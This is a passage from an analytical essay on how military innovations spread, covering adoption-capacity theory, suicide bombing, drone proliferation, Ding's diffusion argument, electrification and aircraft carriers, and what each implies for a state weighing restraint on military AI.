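Horowitz answered that the founding date was the right measure, because the theory predicts that groups founded before suicide bombing began in the early 1980s should be less likely to adopt it. He also ran new tests with another measure of age, including one that left out groups that had ended before 1987. Gilli and Gilli welcomed the tests but thought they did not solve the problem. A group active from 1977 to 1987 saw very few suicide attacks, while one active from 1987 to 1997 lived through suicide campaigns by the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka and by Hamas. Earlier groups could therefore have adopted suicide bombing less often because they had fewer examples to imitate, even if they were just as flexible.

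The dispute over size was less conclusive. Gilli and Gilli argued that Christensen's work is about large organizations, so size should predict failure better than age. Horowitz called size irrelevant to his theory, but Gilli and Gilli pointed to a footnote in his article where he wrote that size might reduce adoption but that data were lacking. They collected data in four bands, from under 100 members to over 10,000. Size had no effect in some tests, and in others larger groups were more likely to adopt. Horowitz said the bands were too wide, since groups of 100 and 1,000 could fall into the same one.

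Their other objection was that groups differ in how much they stand to gain from adopting. They measured this by the number of tanks and other armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the army a group was fighting, reasoning that a better-protected enemy is harder to hit by ordinary means. Groups facing more mechanized armies were more likely to adopt. When they included this measure, Horowitz's key variable was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level in seven of nine models.

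Horowitz replied that tanks have little to do with the usual targets, such as police stations and bases, or the Israeli buses that Hamas bombed in the 1990s, and that the data stop in 2001, before the tactic's busiest decade. Gilli and Gilli answered that 76.7% of suicide attacks hit security or political targets, which are usually guarded, and that later figures would mislead because some countries raised military spending in response to terrorism. Armoured vehicles are still a crude measure of how well a police station is protected. Age could also have an effect even though it loses statistical significance, since 41 adopters are too few to separate two influences easily. The suicide-terrorism test therefore cannot support the theory, but the exchange does not show that the theory is false. Gilli and Gilli accept that organization affects military innovation in general, and in separate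 work they found that organization slows the spread of drone warfare.

### Could not, or would not

The larger problem is that 192 of the 233 groups never adopted suicide attacks, and Horowitz's data don't show which of them were unable to and which didn't want to. The Provisional Irish Republican Army, for example, judged an operation's success partly by whether its own members stayed safe and civilian casualties stayed low. Horowitz treats these criteria as a sign of rigid organization, but they could equally be the preferences of a group that had considered the harm suicide attacks would do to it.

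Stathis Kalyvas and Ignacio Sanchez Cuenca argue that a group that depends partly on the surrounding population may avoid suicide bombing for fear of angering it. Horowitz accepts that this could affect a group's interest in the tactic, but he points out that the Tamil Tigers had similar ties to their population and carried out more suicide attacks than any other group between 1981 and 2003. Braun and Genkin (2014), in *Cultural Resonance and the Diffusion of Suicide Bombings*, argue that organizational capacity does not explain every case and that culture also matters, particularly how collectivist a society is.

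A failed attempt to adopt an innovation is better evidence of incapacity than non-adoption alone. The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia reportedly tried to adopt suicide bombing and failed, so it at least had the will. Inability is harder to distinguish from unwillingness in states, because they have more ways to do without an innovation and their interests vary more. The Yale reviewer notes that North Korea built nuclear weapons despite being very poor, and that South Korea gave up its programme after the United States extended its nuclear protection.

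A state considering restraint should distinguish rivals that lack the capacity to use military AI from those that lack only the will. A rival that lacks the capacity may need years of reform to acquire it. If it lacks only the will, a new leader or a frightening intelligence report could change its policy in a week, although building the forces would still take time. The state should therefore give little weight to the mere absence of a fielded system. It would learn more from programmes that the rival funded but could not make work.

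### The theory applied to AI

In 2018, Horowitz asked how narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task, might change warfare, how it would spread, and how different militaries might use it or be hindered by their own bureaucracies. He expected it to speed up operations and perhaps to make large numbers of cheap systems more valuable than a few excellent ones. He thought armed forces would need new specialists who understood both military operations and algorithms, and would have to promote them.

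He saw two opposing influences on the spread of AI. The cost of training keeps some countries out, but the finished algorithm is software that can spread easily and needs much less power to run than to train. An autonomous version of the Reaper, a remotely piloted American armed drone, would look the same from outside as the present one. He therefore sketched two scenarios.

In the commercial scenario, militaries rely on technology that companies develop for civilian customers. Profit encourages firms elsewhere to copy it, and some developers publish their tools, as Google did with its TensorFlow software in 2015. Countries such as Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore could become leaders or fast followers. Rich countries with small populations would have more reason to try, since AI could replace soldiers they struggle to recruit. Horowitz compares this world to the late nineteenth-century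 competition in steel, chemicals and electricity, which had many entrants, rather than to the two-sided race to the moon. If all had similar technology, the advantage would go to whoever organized best around it, as it did to the German army in 1940, when the French and British also had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft.

In the military-only scenario, the important systems have no civilian equivalent. His main example is software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed. Even an ordinary image-recognition program needs extra protection against jamming, hacking and deception before a soldier can rely on it. Rivals would need espionage or original research to copy such military systems, and competition would mostly be among powers such as the United States, China and Russia.

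Under both scenarios, AI applications fall in different squares of the table. A commercial program that sorts images requires little of the military adopting it and should spread fast. Commercial AI that works best in swarms replacing crewed aircraft would be cheap and disruptive, like blitzkrieg, and would threaten the strongest air forces most. A battle-management system that only a great power could build, and that required commanders to give up decisions they now make, would be closer to carrier warfare. The frontier models that the Pentagon now buys come from commercial firms, as in the first scenario, but a military still has to connect them to its own sensors and weapons, and the second scenario applies to that work.

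Horowitz thought the danger of failing to reorganize was greatest for the leading military power, which tends to believe it is ahead until its lack of imagination matters. He imagined a Chinese military gaining an advantage in Asia because it developed battle-management algorithms faster than the United States or was more willing to use them. Adoption-capacity theory does not explain this willingness, and a state that adopts a policy of restraint gives it up.

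## AI as a general-purpose technology: quick spread or slow gains

Adoption-capacity theory analyzes innovations one at a time, which works better for aircraft carriers than for AI. Horowitz himself compares AI to electricity, as does Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. Both doubt that a single breakthrough will settle who is strongest. Horowitz sees cheap, partly autonomous weapons already reaching almost every country and some militias, while Ding expects the larger gains to take decades and to go to countries with many ordinary engineers.

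Both could be right, because a general-purpose technology affects military power in two ways. As Horowitz explained on ChinaTalk, it directly lets forces do new things, and it makes the economy grow, which later pays for better forces. A state considering holding back needs to know which effect matters sooner and how much frontier AI each requires.

### Precise mass

In the Second World War, a dozen bombers might each drop dozens of bombs to knock out one factory. Half a century later, American planners could choose which window of a building to hit, but their weapons had become so expensive that supplies would run out quickly in a large war. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, Horowitz argues that accuracy no longer has to be expensive, because precision guidance is about fifty years old and has spread widely, commercial factories can make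 the parts, and software can do some of the steering. Almost any country, and even a militia such as the Houthis in Yemen, can therefore have "precise mass", meaning accurate weapons in large numbers.

Much of the effect comes from the cost of defence. The Houthis sent drones worth about $20,000 each at American warships, which fired $2 million missiles at them. Even at one missile per drone, the Americans spent about $100 for every dollar the Houthis spent. Horowitz thinks a rich country can tolerate that against a militia, but not in a war with China or Russia.

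A country gains little by being first with cheap drones, because they are easier to copy than stealth aircraft, which were expensive and had a purely military market.

The drones' guidance software is already far simpler than frontier AI, and jamming may push designers to simplify it further. Drones that coordinate as a swarm must send signals, which an enemy can jam or hack. Horowitz therefore would not be surprised to see one person overseeing perhaps fifty weapons, each steering itself over the last two kilometres without communicating.

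A government that barred its forces from using weapons that steer themselves at the end of their flight would lose the feature that keeps cheap weapons useful under jamming.

### Scharre's argument that the field is level

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) extends the argument to frontier AI. In *Losing the War of the Future* (CNAS, 2026), he discusses the 39-day war in which American forces struck Iran more than 13,000 times without achieving their objectives. He concludes that the United States will have no lasting technological advantage in drones or AI.

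Scharre (2026) argues that Washington can't stop others from fielding small drones because these drones rely on parts from the hobby market, which the Chinese company DJI dominates. Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, partly because of distillation, and he expects every military and armed group to obtain tools like those that helped American planners choose targets in Iran. New models arrive faster than armed forces can integrate them, so the advantage goes to whoever adopts them best. Rough parity is also normal in war, and Stephen Biddle, whom Scharre cites, found that opponents' technology in land wars between 1956 and 1992 was on average less than three years apart.

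The war with Iran supports the argument about cheap weapons better than the argument about AI. Missiles, a much older technology, caused the costliest American losses that Scharre lists, a $300 million radar plane destroyed and five refuelling aircraft hit. His prices also suggest that the attacker's cost advantage could shrink. A $4 million Patriot missile costs 114 times as much as a $35,000 Iranian Shahed drone, but the new Merops interceptor costs about $15,000, less than half the price of the drone. Some estimates put the Shahed at $7,000, in which case the defender would still spend about twice as much as the attacker. A rich country can afford that if it can make enough interceptors.

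Scharre doesn't think everything will level out. He compares computing power to manufacturing capacity in the industrial age, because a military needs a lot of it to use AI throughout its forces. Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' parameters, according to Luong's *Two Loops* (2026), so a small state can have a capable model without the data centres to run it for a whole army. Commanding swarms of thousands of drones would also mean replacing hierarchical command with something looser, and according to adoption-capacity theory, few militaries manage that kind of change.

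He wants Washington and the AI companies to stretch a three-month lead to eighteen months by making distillation harder, and he notes that keeping the strongest models from public release helps. A firm may therefore preserve a national lead by withholding a model from the public while letting its own government use it, but it would give up that lead by never training the model.

### The case that drones would spread slowly

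Gilli and Gilli, who criticized Horowitz's test on suicide bombing, also argued that worries about the spread of drones were exaggerated. *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), published a decade before Scharre's essay, covers surveillance drones, uncrewed combat aircraft and loitering munitions, which wait over an area and then dive into a target. They argued that making advanced weapons takes laboratories, test facilities and experience that a country cannot easily borrow from other fields, and that using the weapons takes organization and infrastructure. Even the United States, Britain, Germany and France, they found, had struggled to produce or adopt such aircraft.

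In *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (The Diplomat, 2016), Gilli and Gilli noted that more than 80 countries already had drones, but compared this to counting a country's trains and ignoring its railways. Most countries lacked the communications satellites and command centres needed to fly drones much beyond 100 kilometres. The Iraqi air force's first drone strike killed Iraqi soldiers. France spent about fifteen years on programmes to build a long-range drone before deciding in 2013 to buy the American Reaper. Rifle fire could bring down many of the drones of the time. Gilli and Gilli concluded that only the richest and most advanced countries would field drones able to affect the global distribution of power, and that use by poor states or armed groups would not promote regional instability.

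Their doubts about particular countries now look mistaken. They pointed out that Turkey had failed to produce its own version of the Predator, the Reaper's simpler predecessor, and described Iran as having a long history of fake weapons. Turkey has since taken much of the drone export market from China, according to Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025), and combatants have used Iranian drones in Ethiopia, Sudan and Ukraine. The same organization's *Proliferation of armed drones continues apace resulting in numerous civilian casualties* counts more than forty states with large armed drones of the Predator type, 22 of which have acquired them since the start of 2021.

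Armed groups took up drones even faster. The number that had carried out at least one drone attack rose from six in 2018 to 91 in 2023, according to Vision of Humanity's *How Drones Have Shaped the Nature of Conflict*. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports that drug cartels' drone attacks in Mexico rose from five in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023. Schwartz, Chin and Bartos argue that drones make conflicts longer, deadlier and harder to resolve, nearly the opposite of what Gilli and Gilli expected.

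### Which states acquired armed drones

Exports help explain why the industrial barrier mattered so little. *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) uses data on countries around the world from 1994 to 2019 to test what made a state more likely to pursue armed drones and to obtain them. Threats such as terrorism were only part of the explanation, and states that sought status were also more likely to pursue them. Whether a state was a democracy had no significant effect up to 2010, but from 2011 to 2019 non-democracies became significantly more likely both to pursue armed drones and to obtain them. The paper attributes this change to China's entry into the export market, which made drones easier to get mainly for non-democracies.

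So Gilli and Gilli may have been right that few countries could build a good drone, but the others could buy one as soon as a single capable exporter was willing to sell. US reluctance to export held other states back only until China offered an alternative. The data end before most of Turkey's sales. The finding about status is also a reason to read the counts cautiously, since a government that buys drones for prestige may never learn to fight with them.

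Gilli and Gilli have a better record on that second problem, the use of drones in battle. Justin Bronk, writing in Foreign Affairs, attributes the success of small, cheap drones in Ukraine to conditions there. Neither side controls the air, both lost many of their best armoured units early on, and neither has managed large-scale combined-arms manoeuvre since mid-2023. Drones might matter less in a war where one side could fly freely. The Iranian case partly counters this argument, because Iran launched thousands of drones even though American aircraft dominated the sky.

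Skill remains a bottleneck, as Gilli and Gilli predicted, but it can spread. Kempkey and colleagues describe a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge. They also cite reports that people linked to cartels joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones, though the cartels' attacks were already increasing before those reports. They write that the transfers so far have involved human skill rather than knowledge of AI.

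The wars since 2022 therefore support Horowitz's view of how fast cheap precision weapons spread. They don't yet show that these weapons can overturn the global balance of power. Iran withstood a much stronger opponent but did not gain the ability to do to the United States what the United States did to it.

### Ding's innovation fallacy

*The Innovation Fallacy* (Ding, 2024) argues that national power goes to the country that spreads an invention through the most industries. Ding thinks leaders in both Washington and Beijing wrongly assume that it goes to the country that invents first. His essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), calls the ability to spread inventions diffusion capacity and distinguishes it from the capacity to make breakthroughs.

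Ding's evidence comes from earlier industrial revolutions. In the early nineteenth century, Britain's rivals had better higher education for scientists and engineers, but Britain's mechanics' institutes taught applied mechanics to a much wider public, and Britain put iron machinery to work in many trades. Around 1900 the United States did not make the most sophisticated machine tools, but it used machine tools in almost every branch of industry. By 1907 American factories had more than twice as much machine horsepower per worker as British or German ones. In an interview reprinted as *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding adds that the Soviet Union was a leading innovator in electricity, but the United States far surpassed it in putting the technology to use.

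For AI, Ding counted universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, a rough measure of where a country can train AI engineers. The United States had 159 and China 29. On an index of access to information technology, China ranked 83rd in the world, 67 places behind the United States. He concluded that the United States was well placed, provided it kept training people and did not spend all its effort on guarding breakthroughs.

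Those figures are more than two years old, and the measure is crude, because a university can train competent engineers without publishing at the top conferences. Chinese policy has also moved towards what Ding recommends. The government's AI Plus initiative aims for 70% adoption in key sectors by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to CNAS's *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* (2026). The targets conflict with the wish to protect jobs, and one Chinese court has ruled that replacing a worker with AI is not a valid reason for dismissal. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers aim to put AI to use rather than to reach AGI. If Ding is right, wide use of AI in Chinese industry would endanger the United States more than a Chinese laboratory passing OpenAI for a few months.

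Ding's theory is mainly about economic growth. He told the Senate's intelligence committee that his testimony had less bearing on other ways AI might affect national security (Ding 2023). He covered the military side in a separate study.

### How electricity reached armed forces

In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) examine what happened when armed forces adopted electricity. They expected a general-purpose technology to improve many military activities rather than just one weapon, to raise the output of weapons factories, and to have its main effects late. Their "industrial dependency hypothesis" is that the militaries that can draw on a strong civilian industry in the technology gain the most.

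"Engines of Power", a paper by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, traces military uses of electricity from the mid-nineteenth century to the end of the First World War, drawing on trade journals and the writings of figures such as Bradley Fiske, an American admiral and inventor. Electricity changed war through searchlights, telephones, the centralized firing of ships' guns and, above all, radio. Contemporaries predicted these changes poorly: in 1904 even Fiske saw no military use for radio, and in 1911 a magazine described a future war fought with waves of electricity that consumed everything in their path.

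Militaries and factories were slow to adopt radio and electricity. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet had wireless sets by 1900, but its global network was still patchy in 1914. Germany did not equip its air force with a full set of radio equipment until 1938. The American navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, because captains saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the horsepower in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55% in 1919, in time to help with the mass production of weapons.

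To test the industrial hypothesis, Ding and Dafoe compared Britain with Russia. In 1904 Russia became the first country to use electronic countermeasures in combat, when it jammed the radios of Japanese battleships. Its army promoted electricity by training scientists, funding research and buying more electrical equipment than anyone else in the country. But Russia had no leading electrical firms and too few skilled people, and it imported essential parts such as high-voltage transformers. When the First World War cut off those imports, Russian industry could not replace them.

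At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Russians lacked the equipment and training to encrypt their messages, so the Germans read the army's marching orders and went on to capture 100,000 men. Britain, which had a much stronger electrical industry, broke German ciphers and tracked German ships by their radio traffic.

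Russia was poorer than Britain, and its armed forces may have been worse at change. Ding and Dafoe tried to rule this out by looking at submarines, which have few uses outside the military. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, some of them as good as any abroad. Its navy could evidently adopt a difficult new weapon when it did not depend on a broad industry.

The comparison helps, but submarines are an imperfect control because they ran on electric batteries under water and Russia depended on Germany for their engines. A navy can also concentrate its best people on 18 boats, which an army of millions can't do with telephones. Two countries and one technology are weak evidence for a general law, and Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that a single case provides only limited support.

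### How this differs from adoption-capacity theory

Ding and Dafoe accept that a military's own money and flexibility, the two factors Horowitz examines, may explain who adopts a particular application, since searchlights required less of an army than wireless did. But they argue that a strong civilian industry helps with all applications, and that flexibility within the armed forces cannot fully replace it. The Russian army, for example, was keen to electrify but failed.

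They also count adoption differently: an army with one AI-guided drone has not absorbed AI, just as an army that buys a dynamo has not electrified. Because civilian technology may be easy to buy but still take decades to use well, they reject one scenario Horowitz offered in 2018, in which commercially driven AI would narrow the gaps between militaries.

*The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) explains why governments tend to neglect the industrial base. It rates how strategic an asset is by multiplying its importance, the size of the costs or benefits that fall on people other than its owner, and the degree to which those effects stay within one nation. Electricity between 1890 and 1920 scored high because its benefits spread across the whole economy, so no firm or branch of the armed forces had reason to invest enough in it. The same reasoning applies to training AI engineers,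 many of whom will end up working for someone else.

The weakest part of the theory may be its timetable. Ding and Dafoe estimated that if AI followed the pace of electricity, its main military effects could take until around the 2050s, counting from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s. Americans have taken up general-purpose AI faster than they took up the internet, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But reported use in American industry ranged from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture, which looks more like the early years of electrification. The main reason to expect a shorter wait is that AI may help with its own adoption, a possibility that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also describes.

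### What each view implies for a state that holds back

Both views suggest that the losses from a pause in frontier training would be tolerable. If Horowitz and Scharre are right, a pause would change little against small adversaries and would give up part of a short lead over China. Horowitz adds that commercial competition among AI companies will probably be long, so a country that falls behind would have time to catch up. If Ding is right, a delay of some months is small in a process that lasts decades.

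If precise mass decides wars, a military that accepted a ban on weapons that choose or follow targets by themselves could struggle within a few years, even against quite poor opponents. Ding and Dafoe, however, expect AI to matter more in communications, logistics, intelligence and manufacturing than in weapons. If they are right, a country that accepted the ban but kept those other uses would lose much less.

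Ding's theory points to a different danger, that restraint could shrink the civilian base. A law that stopped new training runs but left existing models on sale would mostly spare that base, while a law that drove students and companies out of the field would do damage that was slow to repair. Russia's electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

We can tell the two accounts apart by watching states that can get the same open-weight models and drone parts as everyone else but have little AI industry of their own. If Horowitz and Scharre are right about levelling, such states should within several years be using AI for maintenance, supply, intelligence and cyber operations about as well as the great powers do. If Ding and Dafoe are right, these states will have a few striking successes, as Russia did in 1904, and fall further behind in everything else. A cut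 in their imports of parts or chips would be a sharper test, because it would show how much of their capability they could maintain alone. Smaller states have done best so far in drone guidance, but success in that one application fits both accounts.

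## Aircraft carriers: who learned to use them

The aircraft carrier is adoption-capacity theory's standard example of an innovation that requires both a lot of money and major organizational change. Carriers have existed for a century, long enough to show who mastered them and how countries fared without them.

Britain built the first aircraft carrier in 1918. Its navy was the world's best at using battleships, and according to Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, it first wanted carriers to launch planes that spotted targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies turned the carrier into a mobile airfield whose aircraft did the attacking. In December 1941, six Japanese carriers sent 350 aircraft against Pearl Harbor and disabled most of the US Pacific Fleet's battleships. Three days later, Japanese naval bombers flying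 from land sank two British capital ships, *Prince of Wales* and *Repulse*, which had no carrier with them. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Incubate Innovation*, the Royal Navy went in roughly 25 years from being the leading naval power to being clearly outclassed by the American and Japanese navies.

The Americans were less far-sighted than this version suggests. *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire* (Jones, 2026) describes a 1929 exercise in which the carrier *Saratoga* surprised the defenders of the Panama Canal, and another in 1932 in which *Lexington* staged a mock air attack on Pearl Harbor, but the official reports focused on operational shortcomings. In 1939 Admiral Ernest King was still warning against using carriers for sustained strikes. The carrier became the Pacific Fleet's main weapon largely because the Japanese had wrecked its battleships. Till (1996) judges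 in *Adopting the aircraft carrier* that all three navies underestimated air power at sea, the British most and the Japanese least.

### What made carriers hard to use

A carrier pilot lands on a short, moving deck, and early carriers often had aircraft parked at the far end. Jets made landing more dangerous because they came in faster, and they accelerated too slowly to take off without a catapult. *The Development of the Angled-Deck Aircraft Carrier* (2011), by the historians Hone, Friedman and Mandeles, describes how British engineers first tried a rubber deck on which jets without wheels would skid to a stop. The first piloted landing, in 1947, nearly killed the test pilot. Later landings succeeded, but the rubber deck left too little room for aircraft waiting to take off. In 1951 Captain Dennis Cambell proposed angling the landing area to one side, so that a pilot who missed the arresting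 wires could fly off and try again.

The British also invented the steam catapult and the optical landing aid. The US Navy adopted all three inventions and had the money to build large ships around them, so Britain was overtaken a second time, by an ally it had shared the ideas with.

*Aircraft Carrier Flight Operations at Sea* found that crews rely on highly unusual formal and informal rules, which they follow almost unconsciously. A rival can't acquire these rules by buying a carrier.

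The Americans learned how to protect their carriers from losing some of them. In the Guadalcanal campaign of 1942, Jones writes, carriers sailed alone or in loose pairs, their launch schedules conflicted, and the controllers directing defending fighters were unreliable. Japanese forces sank *Wasp* and *Hornet*. The captain of the damaged *Enterprise* wrote that "what is urgently needed is a sound doctrine". By early 1944 the Navy was sailing its carriers in close groups with standard deck routines. Each group had rooms where specialists combined radar and radio reports into a continuous picture of the sky, and every fighter carried a transponder that marked it as friendly. A common doctrine issued in mid-1943 let commanders move a carrier between groups without retraining its crew.

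Japan started the war with better carrier aircraft and more experienced pilots, but it trained new pilots slowly and in small numbers. Its navy also demanded speed, range and agility from aircraft with weak engines, so designers left out armour and self-sealing fuel tanks (Tsukamoto, 2016, *Japan's "Carrier Revolution" in the Interwar Period*). This made it even harder to keep its small corps of pilots alive.

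Careers mattered as much as training. According to *Innovation in Carrier Aviation* (Hone, Friedman and Mandeles, 2011), the US Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics, founded in 1921, controlled the training of aviators and to some degree their promotion. In the 1920s Congress required carrier captains to be aviators, so an ambitious young officer could fly and still hope for command. Britain, by contrast, merged its naval air service into the new Royal Air Force in 1918, and the navy did not regain control until 1939. A US Navy history says that this had serious consequences in the war. By November 1944 an American scheme was supplying 44% of the Royal Navy's pilots, and only 12 of the 124 aircraft in a British carrier raid on Sumatra the following January were British-made.

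Japan gave its naval aviators their own career path and department, but two practices limited their influence within the navy. Japan promised Naval Academy graduates promotion as far as captain, which restricted how many officers it could take in, and it funded personnel only after approving the procurement budget.

Tsukamoto's comparison with submarines is a problem for adoption-capacity theory. The same navy that excelled with carriers used its submarines to support the battle fleet instead of to sink merchant ships, and it hardly changed this even as American submarines sank more than half of the shipping tonnage Japan lost in the war. Aviators had more independence than submariners, and their planned role turned out to be useful, while submariners would have had to abandon theirs. If one service can be flexible in one branch and rigid in another, a single estimate of a country's organizational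 capital will mislead.

The Japanese case also bears on Ding's argument that broad civilian industry decides who benefits from a technology. Japan's economy in 1940 was about a fifth the size of America's and three-fifths the size of Britain's, and it had around 200,000 registered motor vehicles, against 32 million in the United States. Japan still became a leading carrier power by concentrating its effort, which favours Horowitz's emphasis on organization. Events after 1942 favour Ding's argument, because the United States ended the war with 17 new large carriers, 8 light ones and 77 small escort carriers, which Japan could not match.

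### The Soviet and Chinese attempts

The Soviet Union developed carriers gradually. Its *Moskva*-class ships of the 1960s held 14 helicopters, but only four could take off or land at once, and CIMSEC, a maritime security think tank, reports that the navy found the ships insufficient. Ships carrying vertical take-off jets followed in the 1970s. The first Soviet carrier able to operate conventional fighters entered service around the time the country collapsed, and its unfinished sister ship was left in a Ukrainian yard. The slow progress was probably partly a choice, because Soviet admirals mostly wanted to defend waters near home and sink American carriers, and they had submarines and missile-carrying bombers for both jobs.

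A Chinese buyer acquired the unfinished ship in 1998, and China commissioned it as the *Liaoning* in 2012. The *Shandong* followed in 2019 and the *Fujian*, the first with catapults, in November 2025. Chinese experts quoted in *One year on, Fujian carrier pushes toward full combat capability* (Liang and Guo, 2026) say that the *Fujian* can sail, launch and recover aircraft and do basic training with escorts, but still has to show that it can launch aircraft at high intensity for long periods, operate at night and in heavy seas, and share information fully with its escorts. Those are close to the problems the Americans solved in combat in 1943. The article appeared in Global Times, a state newspaper with good reason to flatter the programme, so its list of unfinished work is fairly good evidence that China has not yet solved these problems, more than two decades after the old hull reached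 a Chinese shipyard.

A fourth carrier, the Type 004, is under construction. *Tracking China's Fourth Aircraft Carrier* (Funaiole, Hart and colleagues, 2026) measured its hull at 322 metres in satellite images from October, already longer than the *Fujian*, and says it is probably nuclear-powered. Analysts quoted in Military Times' *China's fourth aircraft carrier, bigger than others and nuclear-powered, nears completion* (2026) expect it to appear as early as 2027, which would be its launch. If it follows the *Fujian*'s timetable, it will enter service around 2031. The US Defense Department expects China to aim for nine carriers by 2035, according to Cole's *China's Next Aircraft Carrier Shaping Up To Be World's Biggest*. To reach nine, China would have to commission six more in about nine years, after taking thirteen to commission its first three.

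### Who has carriers now, and why so few

| Navy | Carriers | Size and type |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | About 333–337 m, nuclear-powered, with catapults |
| China | 3, and one being built | Up to about 316 m; only the *Fujian* has catapults |
| Britain | 2 | About 280 m; jets that take off in a short run and land vertically |
| India | 2 | About 260–285 m; jets take off from a ramp |
| France | 1 | About 260 m, nuclear-powered, with catapults |

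Italy, Spain and Japan have smaller flat-decked ships that carry, or are being adapted to carry, short take-off jets. Russia's one carrier went in for repairs in 2017 and had not returned to service by the end of 2025.

The newest American carrier in service, the *Gerald R. Ford*, cost about $13 billion to build. Forty fighters at $80–100 million apiece add $3–4 billion, not counting radar planes or helicopters. Aircraft can cost more than the ships. Britain's 2015 defence plan, as CIMSEC described it, paired two carriers with an eventual 138 F-35B jets, which would cost nearly $14 billion at $100 million each, though the air force would share them. Zhang Junshe, one of the experts in Liang and Guo's article, says a constant presence at sea requires at least three carriers, because one will be training and another under maintenance. At American prices, three carriers with their fighters would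 cost about $50 billion, and they would still need escorts.

Koyama, Rahman and Sng (2021), in *Sea Power*, explain more generally why so few countries are strong at sea. Using data on over two dozen navies in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, they argue that naval power is more concentrated than land power because naval warfare has high fixed costs and needs a lot of capital. For example, if a country must spend 30 on shipyards, schools and designs before it can build any ships, and then 10 on each ship, one ship costs 40 but ten cost 13 each. Their 2017 draft put the largest army at about 11% of the world's land forces and the US Navy at almost 35% of the world's naval power, though these rough figures come from Wikipedia.

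The draft also models a contest between two fleets, in which a navy of size N₁ beats one of size N₂ with probability

N₁^θ / (N₁^θ + N₂^θ).

The exponent θ measures how much a fleet's size affects its odds of winning. A fleet twice as large as its rival wins two times in three if θ is 1, and eight times in nine if θ is 3. The economists expect size to matter more at sea than on land, because fleets on the open ocean are within each other's reach. But they find that when ships become more expensive, the spending of the leader and its main rival converges, since staying far ahead costs the leader more and more. The exception is when total war looks likely, in which case weaker navies tend to give up. In their data, the six largest navies drew closer together between 1886 and 1913. Those years predate the carrier, and the economists called their draft estimates highly preliminary, but the pattern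 of a few countries in a close race and everyone else shut out fits the battleship era well.

### The Dreadnought

Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906. The ship was faster than earlier battleships, carried only big guns as its main armament and could fight at longer range. The Hoover Institution rates each ship of the type as worth at least two older battleships in gunnery alone. Dreadnoughts therefore reduced the value of every existing fleet, and Britain had the largest. If Britain had 40 old battleships and Germany had 20, Germany would have needed 20 more of the old type to draw level. At Hoover's ratio, 10 dreadnoughts would be enough, provided Britain built none.

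Germany had its first dreadnought in service by 1909. When war broke out in 1914, it had closed much of the gap with Britain, with about 17 modern capital ships to Britain's 29. Germany could follow so quickly partly because a dreadnought was a better version of a ship that navies already knew how to sail and fight. Unlike a carrier, it did not require a new kind of officer or a new idea of what a fleet was for.

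The Dreadnought is the most uncomfortable case for anyone considering restraint, because British restraint would probably have achieved little. American and Japanese designers were already planning ships with the same kind of armament. The argument that others will build it anyway was true of this weapon, which several rich countries wanted and could easily fit into their navies.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited Japan to ten battleships. Tsukamoto found that the Japanese navy responded by trying out cruisers, submarines, land-based bombers and carriers to make up the difference. This agreed restraint limited battleships, but it also pushed a determined rival towards carriers, which made battleships obsolete.

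### What other navies did instead

Most countries never tried to build a carrier force and relied on submarines, anti-ship missiles or the United States instead. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly, Horowitz found that a larger share of naval powers chose such alternatives than had done so after earlier naval innovations.

The Falklands War of 1982 shows how well a counter can work against a weak adopter. Argentina had an old carrier without good escorts. After a British nuclear submarine sank the cruiser *General Belgrano*, the Argentine navy took the carrier back to port, where it stayed for the rest of the war. Argentina did more damage with a handful of Exocet missiles fired by land-based jets than with the carrier.

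A country without carriers seems mainly to have lost military reach. Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay, whose work the Munk School's *The Influence of Sea Power on Politics* summarizes, found that countries investing unusually heavily in sea power could fight farther from home and won more diplomatic recognition, but also ran a higher risk of starting disputes. These results are correlations, and a government with distant ambitions is more likely both to build a navy and to start disputes. Losing reach mattered little to a country that wanted to defend its own coast or had an American alliance. It would have mattered a great deal to the United States in 1942, or to Britain if no ally had been there to supply pilots and planes.

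### What carries over to AI

Britain fell behind in aircraft carriers without choosing to hold back. It invented the carrier and kept building carriers, but two other navies passed it because they organized better around the same technology. A government that worries only about whether its rivals have a better AI model could fall behind in the same way, even if it spends freely on models.

The many countries that came to no harm without carriers are weak evidence that a great power could do without them, because nearly all of those countries lacked the money, the distant interests or both. The useful comparisons are with the few real contenders. Among these, Britain suffered for its lag at sea, while the Soviet Union remained a superpower without a proper carrier.

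Software differs from carriers in several ways that weaken the comparison. The tenth carrier costs nearly as much as the ninth, while a copy of a trained model costs almost nothing, so expense protects a software leader much less than it protects the few major naval powers. Rivals can also see a carrier coming years ahead, as satellite tracking of the Type 004 shows, whereas a new targeting program could reach an entire force overnight. The US Navy went to war with the wrong doctrine even after almost twenty years of peacetime exercises with a technology that changed fairly slowly. A military adopting AI has to write its doctrine around models that developers replace every few months.

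## Nuclear and biological weapons: who could build them and who chose not to

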